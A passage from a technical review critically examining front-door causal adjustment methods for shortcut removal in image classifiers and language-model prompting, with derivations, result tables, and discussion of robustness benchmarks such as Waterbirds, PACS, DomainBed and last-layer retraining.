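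CIB reached 76.3% on unshifted images and 64.6% under the mildest shift. Without label mixing it still reached 76.1% and 62.5%, so most of its advantage over ResNet-18 came from other parts of the model. Using four context images instead of one improved accuracy noticeably, while the number of weight samples made little difference. But this was measured on the unshifted test images, where removing a shortcut should not help. Adding a random image to the input's representation introduces noise, and averaging over more images may simply reduce that noise.

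### Repainting a picture in another's style

Nguyen and colleagues turn each pair into a new picture that has the content of x and the style of x′. They use two techniques. The version called FAST uses a style-transfer network known as AdaIN. An encoder computes feature maps z and z′ for the two pictures, and AdaIN gives each channel of z the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same channel in z′:

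z̃ = μ(z′) + σ(z′) (z − μ(z)) / σ(z).

FAST usually blends z̃ with z to apply the change only in part. A decoder then turns the result into a picture. FAFT instead uses a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into amplitudes (how strong each spatial pattern is) and phases (where the patterns lie). FAFT keeps the phases of x and mixes the amplitudes of both pictures. A third version, FAGT, uses both techniques.

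For each x, the method draws three style pictures from different training domains and computes the class probabilities F for x and for each repainted picture x̃_k. With K = 3 style pictures, the loss for FAST and FAFT is

−log [β F_y(x) + (1 − β)/K Σ_k F_y(x̃_k)],

where y is the label of x. Nguyen and colleagues keep the original picture in the average because the repainted pictures vary so much that training became unstable without it. They tuned β on validation data, in a range of 0.25 to 0.55 for FAST.

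The front-door formula gives the input x no extra weight, and adding any leaves more of the confounding in place. Drawing equally from each domain also departs from the formula, which weights images by their frequency.

Style transfer also takes only colours and textures from x′ and is designed to keep the content of x. If x shows an elephant on green grass, the grass may turn brown, but it will still be there. The method can therefore weaken a shortcut based on the colour green, but it is less suited to one based on a lake or a second object.

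A more basic difference is how the images are labeled. In the front-door formula, P(Y | z, x′) varies with x′ because x′ contains information about the confounder. Nguyen and colleagues give every repainted picture the label of x, which teaches the classifier to ignore style. If the classifier learned this perfectly, it would give the same prediction for every x′, and averaging would be unnecessary.

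### Averaging during training and at prediction time

On PACS, each method trains on three of the four domains and is tested on the fourth. ERM averaged 79.5% over the four choices of test domain, and FAGT averaged 86.8%. To find out where the gain came from, Nguyen and colleagues first trained a version that used the repainted pictures as ordinary data augmentation, then added the causal loss, and finally added the averaging at prediction time.

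The augmented version reached 84.8%, so augmentation accounts for 5.3 of the 7.3 points. The causal loss added only 0.1 points, which is unsurprising because the two versions differ mainly in the order of two operations. Ordinary augmentation averages the log losses of the repainted pictures, while the causal loss averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm.

The causal loss may even have a disadvantage, because each repainted picture influences the weight update in proportion to the probability the network already assigns to the right label. If three repainted pictures have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the third gets only 5% of the influence, although it shows most clearly where the classifier depends on style.

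Averaging at prediction time added another 1.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the front-door formula, which is that repainting moves an unfamiliar picture back into the styles the classifier was trained on. Park, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Style Shifting*, tested almost exactly this idea without any averaging. If a test picture's style is far from all the training domains, their method gives its features the mean and standard deviation of the nearest domain, and the network then makes one prediction. They applied it to several existing methods, including MixStyle, which mixes the styles of different pictures during training. The table shows accuracy on each PACS domain when it was left out of training:

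| Version | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAGT pictures as augmentation | 84.8 | 78.8 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| With causal loss | 85.1 | 79.1 | 96.4 | 79.0 | 84.9 |
| With averaging at prediction time | 87.5 | 80.9 | 96.9 | 81.9 | 86.8 |
| MixStyle | 82.5 | 79.4 | 95.9 | 74.1 | 83.0 |
| MixStyle with style shifting | 82.6 | 80.0 | 95.9 | 78.7 | 84.3 |

Style shifting added 1.3 points on average, almost all on sketches, whose style is furthest from the other domains. Moving pictures into familiar styles could therefore explain much of FAGT's gain on sketches. It explains less of the gain on art, where style shifting hardly helped but FAGT's averaging added 2.4 points. Ensembling may explain the rest, since FAGT averages predictions over the original picture and six repainted versions. When Park and colleagues trained on a single domain, so most test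 pictures were in unfamiliar styles, style shifting raised MixStyle's average from 52.8% to 60.4%.

In their ablation, Nguyen and colleagues did not test a model trained with ordinary augmentation that averaged only at prediction time. If that model also reached about 86.8%, the causal loss would be unnecessary. Predicting from one repainted picture instead of several would help separate the effect of familiar styles from that of ensembling. They did vary the number of style pictures in FAST from one to four, and found that more pictures often helped and that balancing them across domains helped further.

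FAGT also had higher accuracy than ERM on two other collections. It scored 66.4% against 64.2% on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and 81.3% against 73.7% on Digits-DG, which combines four sets of digits. FACT, an earlier method that uses the same Fourier mixing without the front-door formula, had slightly higher published scores of 66.6% and 81.6%. On PACS, FACT's published score was 84.6%, close to the 84.8% that Nguyen and colleagues got from augmentation alone.

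Repainting also makes prediction slower. Testing on PACS took 107 seconds with FAST, compared with 4 seconds for ERM.

### A gradient step in place of a second input

CICF uses x′ for a gradient step before it classifies x. Li and colleagues reason that training pictures influence one another's predictions through the weights. With θ for the weights of f, the late part of the network, their model is

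P(Y | z, x′) = f_{θ − αg(x′)}(h(x)).

Here g(x′) is the gradient of the loss on x′ and its label, and α is the step size. The front-door formula then requires an average over x′, which would mean one step and one prediction for every training picture. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this:

f_{θ − αg(x′)}(h(x)) ≈ f_θ(h(x)) − α g(x′) · ∇_θ f_θ(h(x)).

Only g(x′) depends on x′, so averaging the right-hand side replaces g(x′) with the average gradient ḡ = Σ_x′ P(x′) g(x′). Applying the expansion in reverse gives

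P(Y | do(x)) ≈ f_{θ − αḡ}(h(x)).

One step along the average gradient therefore replaces all the separate steps. During training, CICF takes this step temporarily, measures the loss on another batch of images, and updates the original weights to reduce that loss.

This result undermines the causal interpretation, because ḡ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss. The estimate of P(Y | do(x)) is what the network would predict after one more step of ordinary training. Once ordinary training has converged, ḡ is zero, so the estimate equals the network's prediction and still depends on the shortcut.

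Training with this loss does not rule out the shortcut either. The temporary step only leads to another set of weights, so the loss after it cannot be lower than the lowest loss ERM can reach. If CICF computed ḡ exactly, the step would be zero at ERM's best solution, so that solution would also minimise the CICF loss, even if it relied on the background. CICF's benefits must therefore come from the path training takes or from the use of small batches.

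The derivation wrongly equates the effect of training on x′ with the evidence that x′ provides about the confounder, without establishing any connection between them.

CICF also makes no adjustment at prediction time and classifies test images with an ordinary forward pass. Li and colleagues criticise CATT for having to model interventions during testing.

### Clustered sampling and the link to MAML

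Computing ḡ exactly would require a pass through the whole training set for every update, so CICF estimates it from 256 pictures. It first divides each class into three clusters, which makes 21 clusters for the seven classes of PACS, and then draws pictures from each cluster in proportion to its size. If P_k is the share of pictures in cluster k and σ_k² the variance of their gradients, the variance of the estimate is approximately

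Σ_k P_k σ_k² / 256,

compared with σ²/256 for random sampling, where σ² is the variance over all pictures. Li and colleagues argue that each σ_k² is smaller than σ². That need not be true of every cluster, but the weighted average of the σ_k² can't exceed σ², so their conclusion holds.

Clustered sampling did 0.7 points better than random sampling on PACS. A more accurate ḡ would be an odd explanation for the gain, since it brings CICF closer to the exact version, which ERM's solution already minimises. Li and colleagues also describe a variant that draws equally from every cluster, which gives rare kinds of picture more weight and could improve robustness by itself.

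The training procedure closely resembles MAML, a meta-learning method from 2017 that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML also takes a temporary step on one batch, measures the loss on another, and updates the original weights. To first order, the loss after the step is

L_B(θ) − α g_A · g_B,

where A is the batch used for the step and B the one used for the loss. Training therefore favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch also helps with the other. If the batches come from different domains, this rewards features that are useful in both. CICF draws both batches from the pooled training data, so it doesn't need domain labels, but it also lacks this direct comparison between domains.

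Li and colleagues conclude from the resemblance that MAML works because it learns causal features. The resemblance could equally mean that CICF is a form of MAML that samples its batches differently. CICF worked best with a shallow mediator, which leaves most of the network in f. Most of the network then takes part in the temporary step, which makes the method even more like MAML.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on four collections. VLCS combines photographs from four sources. They ran the comparison with simple augmentation and again with AutoAugment, a stronger set of automatically chosen image changes. The figures are average accuracies on the domains left out of training:

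| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 64.2 | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| ERM with MAML | 79.6 | 64.5 | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| ERM with CICF | 81.9 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| AutoAugment | 82.1 | 65.6 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| AutoAugment with MAML | 81.4 | 64.5 | 80.3 | 72.6 |
| AutoAugment with CICF | 85.3 | 66.2 | 81.7 | 74.7 |

CICF was more accurate than ERM on all four collections, but only by half a point on Office-Home, where accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1% on art and rose from 48.7% to 52.0% on clip art. CICF did better than MAML on PACS and VLCS, but with simple augmentation the two were level on Digits-DG. AutoAugment alone matched or beat CICF with simple augmentation on three of the four collections. But adding CICF to AutoAugment improved results further, by 3.2 points on PACS, so CICF provides a benefit beyond that of stronger augmentation.

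CICF's advantage may come partly from using more data per update. Each update uses 256 images for the temporary step and another 84 for the loss. A fairer baseline would give ERM the same 340 images per update. Another baseline would take the temporary step on the 84 images used for the loss, which would keep the two-step procedure but remove the influence of other images.

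## Sampled reasoning text as the mediator in language models

People who use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it or inspect its features, but they can ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a natural mediator because it comes between the question and the answer, and repeated sampling produces different chains for the same prompt. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes the prompt as X, the chain as Z and the model's answer as Y. The hidden confounder C is bias from the pre-training corpus, which leads models to associate certain phrases with certain answers.

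### From forty chains to one answer

Causal Prompting has five steps:

1. Combine the question with a few similar solved examples, and sample 40 chains of reasoning from the model.
2. Turn each chain into a vector with BERT, a small language model, and sort the vectors into eight clusters. Zhang and colleagues first train BERT to place a chain close to the larger model's paraphrase of it and far from other chains.
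3. Take the chain nearest each cluster centre as the representative, z_k. The cluster's share of the 40 chains estimates P(z_k | x).
4. Search the training set for examples whose wrong chains resemble z_k. Show the model one to three of them, each with a wrong chain and a corrected one, then ask it to improve z_k and answer the question. The shares of the answers in ten samples estimate P(Y | do(z_k)).
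5. Choose the answer with the highest total Σ_k P(z_k | x) P(Y | do(z_k)).

The inner average of the front-door formula runs over other prompts x′, weighted by their frequency. Step 4 replaces this average, keeping the test question the same and changing only the examples. Zhang and colleagues call this a prompting version of NWGM, but it selects examples instead of averaging them. Random examples would be closer to P(x′), but they lowered accuracy on algebra problems from 62.8% to 53.0%. Step 4 also has the model rewrite z_k, whereas do(z_k) means holding it fixed.

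### Two published examples

In one worked example from Causal Prompting, a merchant wants the larger profit from either $5,000 of jewellery that rises 2.5% or $8,000 of gadgets that rise 1.2%. The answer is $125, from the jewellery. Some reasoning chains calculate both profits correctly but then choose the gadgets, which earn $96, because their total value is higher. In a majority vote, $96 wins by 19 chains to 18. Causal Prompting gives $125 a weight of 0.76 and $96 a weight of 0.17.

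The clustering caused this reversal. Six of the eight representatives answered $125, and their clusters contain 33 of the 40 chains. If the vote counts the same 40 chains, at least 15 of those 33 gave a different answer. The encoder grouped chains with similar wording but different answers, and the method gave each cluster's full weight to its representative's answer. The same error could have favoured $96. Step 4 had little effect because the model mostly repeated the answer of the chain it received.

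The other example asks for the husband of a member of the Walton family. The correct answer, "Sam Walton", scores highest at 0.32, ahead of "John Walton" at 0.29 and "John" at 0.19. "John Walton" and "John" are the same man, so the method would have chosen the wrong answer if it had combined their scores.

### Results on altered test sets

Zhang and colleagues tested sentiment classification about particular features in laptop reviews, textual inference (whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither), and checking claims against evidence. They used original and adversarial test sets, but took the prompt examples only from the original data. The adversarial sentiment set reverses some opinions or adds opposite ones. The inference set adds irrelevant sentences and swaps numbers or antonyms. The fact-checking set pairs claims and evidence with rewritten versions that state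 a contrary fact but keep the same label.

The table compares majority voting over 40 chains with Causal Prompting. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on the original set, then on the adversarial set:

| Model and method | Sentiment | Inference | Fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, voting | 75.2 / 42.6 | 36.9 / 30.0 | 77.8 / 69.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Causal Prompting | 73.0 / 64.7 | 55.1 / 46.3 | 89.0 / 77.1 |
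| LLaMA-3 8B, voting | 80.6 / 73.5 | 76.2 / 57.2 | 93.4 / 79.1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, Causal Prompting | 79.8 / 78.7 | 76.7 / 58.6 | 95.4 / 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5, voting | 79.9 / 71.8 | 76.9 / 56.1 | 91.0 / 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting | 82.3 / 79.0 | 80.7 / 62.5 | 94.6 / 82.5 |

Causal Prompting did better on every adversarial set. The sentiment results are what we would expect from removing a shortcut, with large gains on altered reviews and small losses on the originals for two models. But in the other two tasks, LLaMA-2 improved more on the original sets than on the adversarial ones. Its accuracy with voting on the inference task was barely above the one in three expected from guessing, so the corrected examples may have taught it the task rather than removed a shortcut. All three models tested are far behind current ones.

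These results also depend on leaving some answers unadjusted. The method skips steps 2 to 5 when the share of chains that agree on an answer reaches a threshold, and the table uses the best threshold for each model and task. Zhang and colleagues list only training and test sets, so they may have chosen the thresholds using the test results. When they adjusted every answer, LLaMA-3's classification accuracy dropped significantly. They explain that the wrong and corrected chains in the examples usually have opposite labels, which leads the model to reverse correct answers. The front-door formula does not include an exemption for confident answers, and a strong shortcut can make a model confident.

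### Voting with the same number of samples

Causal Prompting produces 80 answers on top of the original 40 chains, so some of its gain could come from extra sampling. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods using equal amounts of compute, with up to 100 votes for LLaMA-3. They report that voting levelled off while their method kept improving, so extra votes alone probably don't explain the gain.

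Their ablations are more informative, but cover only mathematics and questions that combine facts from several documents. The table shows LLaMA-3's accuracy, or the percentage of exact matches for the two document sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue:

| Version | School maths | Algebra | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 40 chains | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Causal Prompting | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
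| Majority vote over its 80 answers | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Eight random chains, equal weights | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |

A plain majority vote over the same 80 answers did much worse than the weighted vote. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal adjustment, because the plain vote gives a cluster with one chain as much influence as a cluster with fifteen. Ordinary voting over the 40 chains doesn't have this problem, since common kinds of reasoning get more votes.

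The version in the last row is a better test because it keeps the rewriting step and removes only the clustering. Zhang and colleagues say that this version destroys the estimate of P(z | x), but eight random chains with equal weights are an unbiased, though noisy, sample from that distribution. It did clearly better than the 40-chain vote on the document questions but only matched it on algebra, where the whole gain seems to depend on clustering.

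For classification, a fairer baseline would be a majority vote over answers sampled with the same pairs of wrong and corrected chains in the prompt.

### Tables and stereotypes

In *Causality Meets the Table*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply front-door adjustment to questions about tables. Their confounder is the tendency of certain tokens to occur together in pre-training text. Their method, CIT, uses the adjustment to guide how the model generates variants of a question and reasons about them. They report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks and consistent gains across models. Averaging over several wordings could improve accuracy even without confounding, so these gains alone do not show that CIT removes confounding.

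Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, follow nearly the same steps as Causal Prompting to reduce social stereotypes. They tested their method, CFDP, on BBQ, a benchmark in which some questions don't give enough information to choose between two people. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over its 11 categories, was:

| Model | Majority vote | CFDP |
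|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 85.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0 | 97.7 |

CFDP helped most where voting did worst, and didn't help Qwen-3. However, CFDP's prompts include solved examples from the same benchmark, which can teach a model when "can't answer" is the right choice. The description of the voting baseline mentions no such examples.

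In a published example of this, the question is whether a retiree or a high schooler is a risk-taker, and the text doesn't say. One representative chain ended with the high schooler as the answer and another with the retiree. Given corrected examples, the model output "can't answer" in three of five attempts with the first chain and in all five with the second. CFDP therefore produced the right answer because the model departed from the chains it received, but an estimate of P(Y | do(z)) should show which answers follow when the chain is held fixed.

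CFDP's results also depended on the order of the examples, which is not in the formula. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentence completions, reversing the order lowered a combined score for fairness and fluency from 86 to 78 in one setting.

### Whether anything confounds a prompt

In these graphs, Y is the model's answer, which, like an image classifier's prediction, is not confounded with the input. An ordinary vote therefore estimates P(Y | do(x)), the distribution that Causal Prompting is supposed to compute. If the adjusted distribution differs, using it may produce more correct answers, but it is a worse estimate of the prompt's causal effect on the model. If Y is instead the correct answer, the model's reasoning can't be a mediator because it doesn't affect Y.

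The pre-training corpus, like the pre-training data in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, is the same for every input, so it can't be a confounder. Zhang and colleagues also describe C as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written chain. This varies between prompts, but the model computes it from the prompt, so it is a second mediator, through which the prompt can affect the answer without going through the written chain.

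Later papers recognise that the query is fixed. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the standard front-door criterion doesn't apply, and introduces a variant of the formula. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026), which uses short reasoning sketches as the mediator, treats the query as a constant. But if the query is constant, x′ can only be x, so the front-door formula returns P(Y | x), the model's ordinary answer distribution, as it did for attention that retrieved only matching inputs.

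### Written and hidden reasoning

Full mediation requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the written chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that answers don't always follow from the chain, and use them to argue for a hidden confounder. These findings are also evidence against full mediation.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares reasoning text with the model's hidden states as mediators. Its tests include removing a signal from the hidden states, copying the signal from a correct run into an incorrect one, and corrupting the text while preserving the signal. For Qwen3-8B, the results supported hidden states as the mediator in ordinary conditions but text in conditions the paper calls "constitutive", presumably because the written steps do part of the computation there. So whether text can carry the whole effect seems to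 depend on the task.

The chains in Causal Prompting also usually end by stating the answer, so the mediator Z contains the answer Y. This makes full mediation easy to satisfy, but anything that biases the answer also biases the mediator, which the front-door conditions forbid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the confounder C may influence the chain, but they omit that arrow for simplicity. They argue that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. In the merchant example, however, the last step is part of the chain's text. Cutting the chain off before its conclusion would remove the stated answer, but the final step would then take place in the hidden states, outside the mediator.

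Some papers try to correct the causal graph. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the chain as an ordinary front-door mediator for questions that require external knowledge, and uses conditional front-door adjustment instead. The paper on reasoning sketches does the same, with external knowledge as the background variable. This can block a path through that knowledge, but the model's own biases can still affect both the reasoning and the answer. Miao and colleagues replace the chain with informative sentences from the input, because generated chains can be biased. But if the input determines which sentences are selected, the mediator is again deterministic and positivity fails.

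### Chains written for other prompts

Sampling eases the positivity problem. With unrestricted sampling, a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so any chain could in principle follow any prompt. Zhang and colleagues' settings remove this guarantee because they restrict sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. Even without this limit, if each of a chain's 100 tokens had a 1% chance under another prompt, that prompt would produce the chain with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

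Researchers can create the missing pairs by putting a chain into a different prompt, although Yang, Xu and colleagues note that this doesn't force the model to follow the chain. Interpreting such a pair is harder. The front-door formula requires the model's answer when it receives the merchant chain with the question about the Walton family. If the model takes its answer from the chain, averaging over x′ changes nothing because the question has no effect. If it answers the new question, the average includes answers to unrelated questions.

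Restricting x′ to rewordings of the same question, such as those CIT generates, would keep the pairs meaningful. Averaging over them could weaken a shortcut tied to particular words, but not one tied to the question's subject, because every rewording has the same subject.

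## Robustness tests under distribution shift

Accuracy gains are the main evidence that these methods remove shortcuts. Whether a gain supports that claim depends on what changed between the training and test data and what ordinary methods achieve with the same network and labels.

### What each benchmark changes

Waterbirds, coloured MNIST, ImageNet-9 and NICO change how a known shortcut correlates with the label. A classifier that relies on background or colour should lose accuracy on them, so higher accuracy on these datasets is at least relevant to confounding.

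PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG change the style of the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a testbed that runs many methods on seven multi-domain datasets with common code. They point out that in every dataset except coloured MNIST, the domain changes which images occur but probably doesn't affect which label an image should get. If a classifier trained on photos, paintings and cartoons fails on sketches, the reason may be that its training data had no line drawings. A method can therefore improve accuracy on sketches without removing any shortcut. The classifier may also use shortcuts, such as the texture of painted giraffes, but the datasets don't record them, so accuracy can't show whether a method removed them.

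Even a gain on Waterbirds has several possible sources. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

x_core stands for the features that define the label, and a for an attribute such as the background. Suppose a bird on water is too blurred to identify, so the first factor is 1. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds appear on water, which makes the second factor 3.7. Waterbirds make up 23% of the images, so the probability of "waterbird" is 3.7 × 0.23 = 0.85. If birds and backgrounds were unrelated, the second factor would be 1 and the probability 0.23.

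A method can therefore classify more waterbirds on land correctly by predicting "waterbird" more often, which changes the third factor but leaves the shortcut in the second factor unchanged. *Change is Hard* lists Waterbirds under both class imbalance and spurious correlation. It lists the ImageNet-9 backgrounds test and NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, under "attribute generalisation", where the test data contain attributes absent from training.

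### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that a classifier gets right, so it depends on how common each group is. Worst-group accuracy doesn't. The table compares two invented classifiers, using the real group shares from the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Share of training images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99% | 95% |
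| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 95% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 60% | 87% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Average, equal weights | | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 87% |

A looks better on data like the training set, but B looks better on the other two measures. An average is hard to interpret unless the paper says how it weighted the groups.

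*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. A small gap is a good sign only if worst-group accuracy is high, because a classifier can narrow the gap by doing worse on the easy groups.

Worst-group accuracy can conflict with other goals. In *Change is Hard*, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. A diagnostic model could therefore find more of the patients it used to miss but also raise more false alarms.

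### Comparisons without a causal formula

A claim of deconfounding should survive comparison with methods that make no use of an adjustment formula. They differ in how much they need to know about the shortcut:

| Method | How it works | Shortcut labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned ERM | Minimises average loss, with carefully chosen settings | None for training |
| Augmentation | Trains on altered copies of images, such as crops, colour changes or blends | None for training |
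| Ensembling | Averages predictions from several networks or several copies of an image | None for training |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Trains again with more weight on images the first network got wrong | Validation images, for tuning |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data | A small held-out set |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | Every training image |

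*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines in much the same way. But "none for training" can be misleading. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group labels to select the final model, even those that train without them.

Tuning ERM involves choosing the batch size and length of training as well as the learning rate. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured MNIST learned the colour first and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. A method that changes the batch size or the length of training could therefore reduce shortcut reliance for reasons unrelated to its formula.

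Baselines with the same name can score very differently across papers. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 52% in Mao and colleagues' experiments, 69% in *Change is Hard* and 73% in *SAGE* (2026). A method that beat the first baseline by 17 points would only match the second. Some of this variation is chance, since the last two figures have standard deviations of more than 4 points between runs.

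*SAGE* also lists stronger methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels, 89.9% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, ERM had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, at 95.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 44.6%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. An adjustment method that needs no shortcut labels doesn't have to beat Group DRO or DFR, but it should beat DISC, or the paper proposing it should explain why the comparison is unfair.

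An ensemble baseline matters most for adjustment methods that average over other inputs. For a fair comparison, the ensemble would need to make as many predictions per image as the adjustment method.

For methods that split the training data, the natural baseline is another invariance penalty. Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix to their CaaM paper that summing the ordinary loss over the splits looks like the back-door sum but acts like ordinary training. They rely on the invariance penalty to make their method train differently.

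### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a demanding comparison because it is so simple. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network with empirical risk minimization, kept its features, and used logistic regression to fit a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

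They first tested what ERM learns from Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the data, then tested them on ordinary composites and on birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Training images | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
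| 100% on the usual background | 38.4 | 94 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognised birds on a grey background about as well as one trained on balanced data. It had learned the birds' features but gave the background too much weight, which supports the view that shortcut learning is often a problem of how a network uses its features. In an appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits were close to the sum of a background part and a bird part, the additive form that many dictionary modules assume.

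A network can have low worst-group accuracy without having learned the shortcut. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored 75.2% on ordinary images, hardly better than the network trained on the usual pairing. Unfamiliar clutter can also lower worst-group accuracy, so a gain may mean that a network has become better at finding the bird rather than less reliant on the background.

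Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on images whose top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and whose bottom half showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the harder classes were digits or clothes, but not when they were cars and trucks. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three cases.

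Later work found limits to last-layer retraining. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026) removed shortcut features from held-out texts and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. DFR reduced this change by 62% for BERT, so more than a third of the reliance on shortcuts remained.

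### DomainBed and "Change is Hard"

For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in 2020. They compared ERM with eight other methods, tried 20 random settings for each, and repeated the whole study three times. The table shows accuracy in per cent on unseen domains, averaged over the seven datasets:

| Images used to choose the model | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
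| A whole training domain, left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than a point on average. Tuned ERM also outperformed all earlier published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against a previous best of 84.5%. They attribute ERM's performance to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

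Nguyen and colleagues' front-door method reached 86.8% accuracy on PACS with the smaller ResNet-18. ERM achieved a similar score without causal adjustment by using a larger backbone and careful training. Combining these approaches might improve accuracy further, but testing this would require running the front-door method in the DomainBed setting.

*Change is Hard* gave a more favourable picture of specialised methods in 2023. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In the hardest setting, with no shortcut labels at any stage, ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9%. Mixup reached 60.0%, Group DRO 64.5% and DFR 66.2%. (Without shortcut labels, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead.)

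DFR still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds in this setting. One likely reason is that the Waterbirds validation images show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so retraining on them provides balanced groups without group labels.

The gains depended on the type of shift. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points under class imbalance. It made no difference when some attributes were rare and slightly lowered accuracy when the test data contained new ones. No approach helped with new attributes, which is a problem for any method meant to remove shortcuts that never vary in the training data.

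### A medical benchmark with reversed pairings

The most informative recent design comes from Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used three datasets, each with a known confounder:

- handwritten digits, low or high, with thin or thick strokes as the confounder
- chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the confounder
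- retinal scans with or without drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial noise filter as the confounder

In training, 95% of the images had the usual pairing of label and confounder. The tests used the original data, a balanced version with no correlation, and an inverted version in which 95% of the images had the pairings that were rare in training. Müller and Berens chose models by validation loss, which did not require the inverted images.

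The tests compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with rebalancing, which repeats rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder more often, and with several methods that separate diagnosis features from confounder features. Adversarial training penalises features from which a second classifier can predict the confounder. Two other methods split the features into two parts and penalise dependence between them. One measures this dependence by distance correlation, and the other by MINE, a neural estimate of mutual information. Every method except ERM needs the confounder's value for each training image.

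Müller and Berens also tested whether the diagnostic features still contained the confounder. Their probe predicted it from the 30 nearest images in feature space, where 50% is chance. Each cell gives AUROC on the inverted test, then the probe's accuracy, both in per cent:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
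| Adversarial training | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 |
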